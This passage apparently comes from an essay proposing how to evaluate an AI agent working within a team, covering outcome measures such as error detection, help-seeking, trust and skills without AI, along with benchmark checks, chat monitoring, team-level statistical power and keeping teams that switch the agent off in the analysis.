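- the quality of the team's work, and the hours people spend correcting the agent
- the share of errors that people catch in the agent's work each month, using a few harmless errors that the researchers plant and later remove
- how often people ask colleagues for help and how often they get an answer, including in private chats without the agent
- trust, belonging and felt responsibility, with the same questions before the agent arrives and every two months afterwards
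- how well people, especially junior staff, do a typical task without AI
- how the team manages when the agent is switched off for two weeks
- the agent's own behaviour

A trial could assess the agent's behaviour using the checks in *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents as coworkers. These include whether an agent brings problems to the person who decides, warns people before a change affects them, and gives clear answers even when they are unwelcome. It would also have to cover the unwritten rules that Team Agent broke, which only the team's members can judge.

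Researchers who count messages only in the main chat will mistake a move to private chats for silence. Monitoring the private chats as well may drive people away from those too, since some of Team Agent's users already felt watched. Asking members to report how many messages they sent, but not what they said, would be less accurate but less likely to change their behaviour.

The number of teams also matters more than the number of employees, because colleagues influence each other. With 20 teams, half of them with an agent, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 1.25 standard deviations, far larger than any gain in the Procter & Gamble experiment. Measuring each team before it gets the agent would help somewhat, but the trial would still need several companies, preferably including some outside the technology industry, where staff may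 be less patient with an agent's mistakes.

Some teams will switch the agent off. Researchers should keep measuring these teams and count them among the teams that received it. Otherwise, only the teams that liked the agent will remain in the data, and the results will look better every month.
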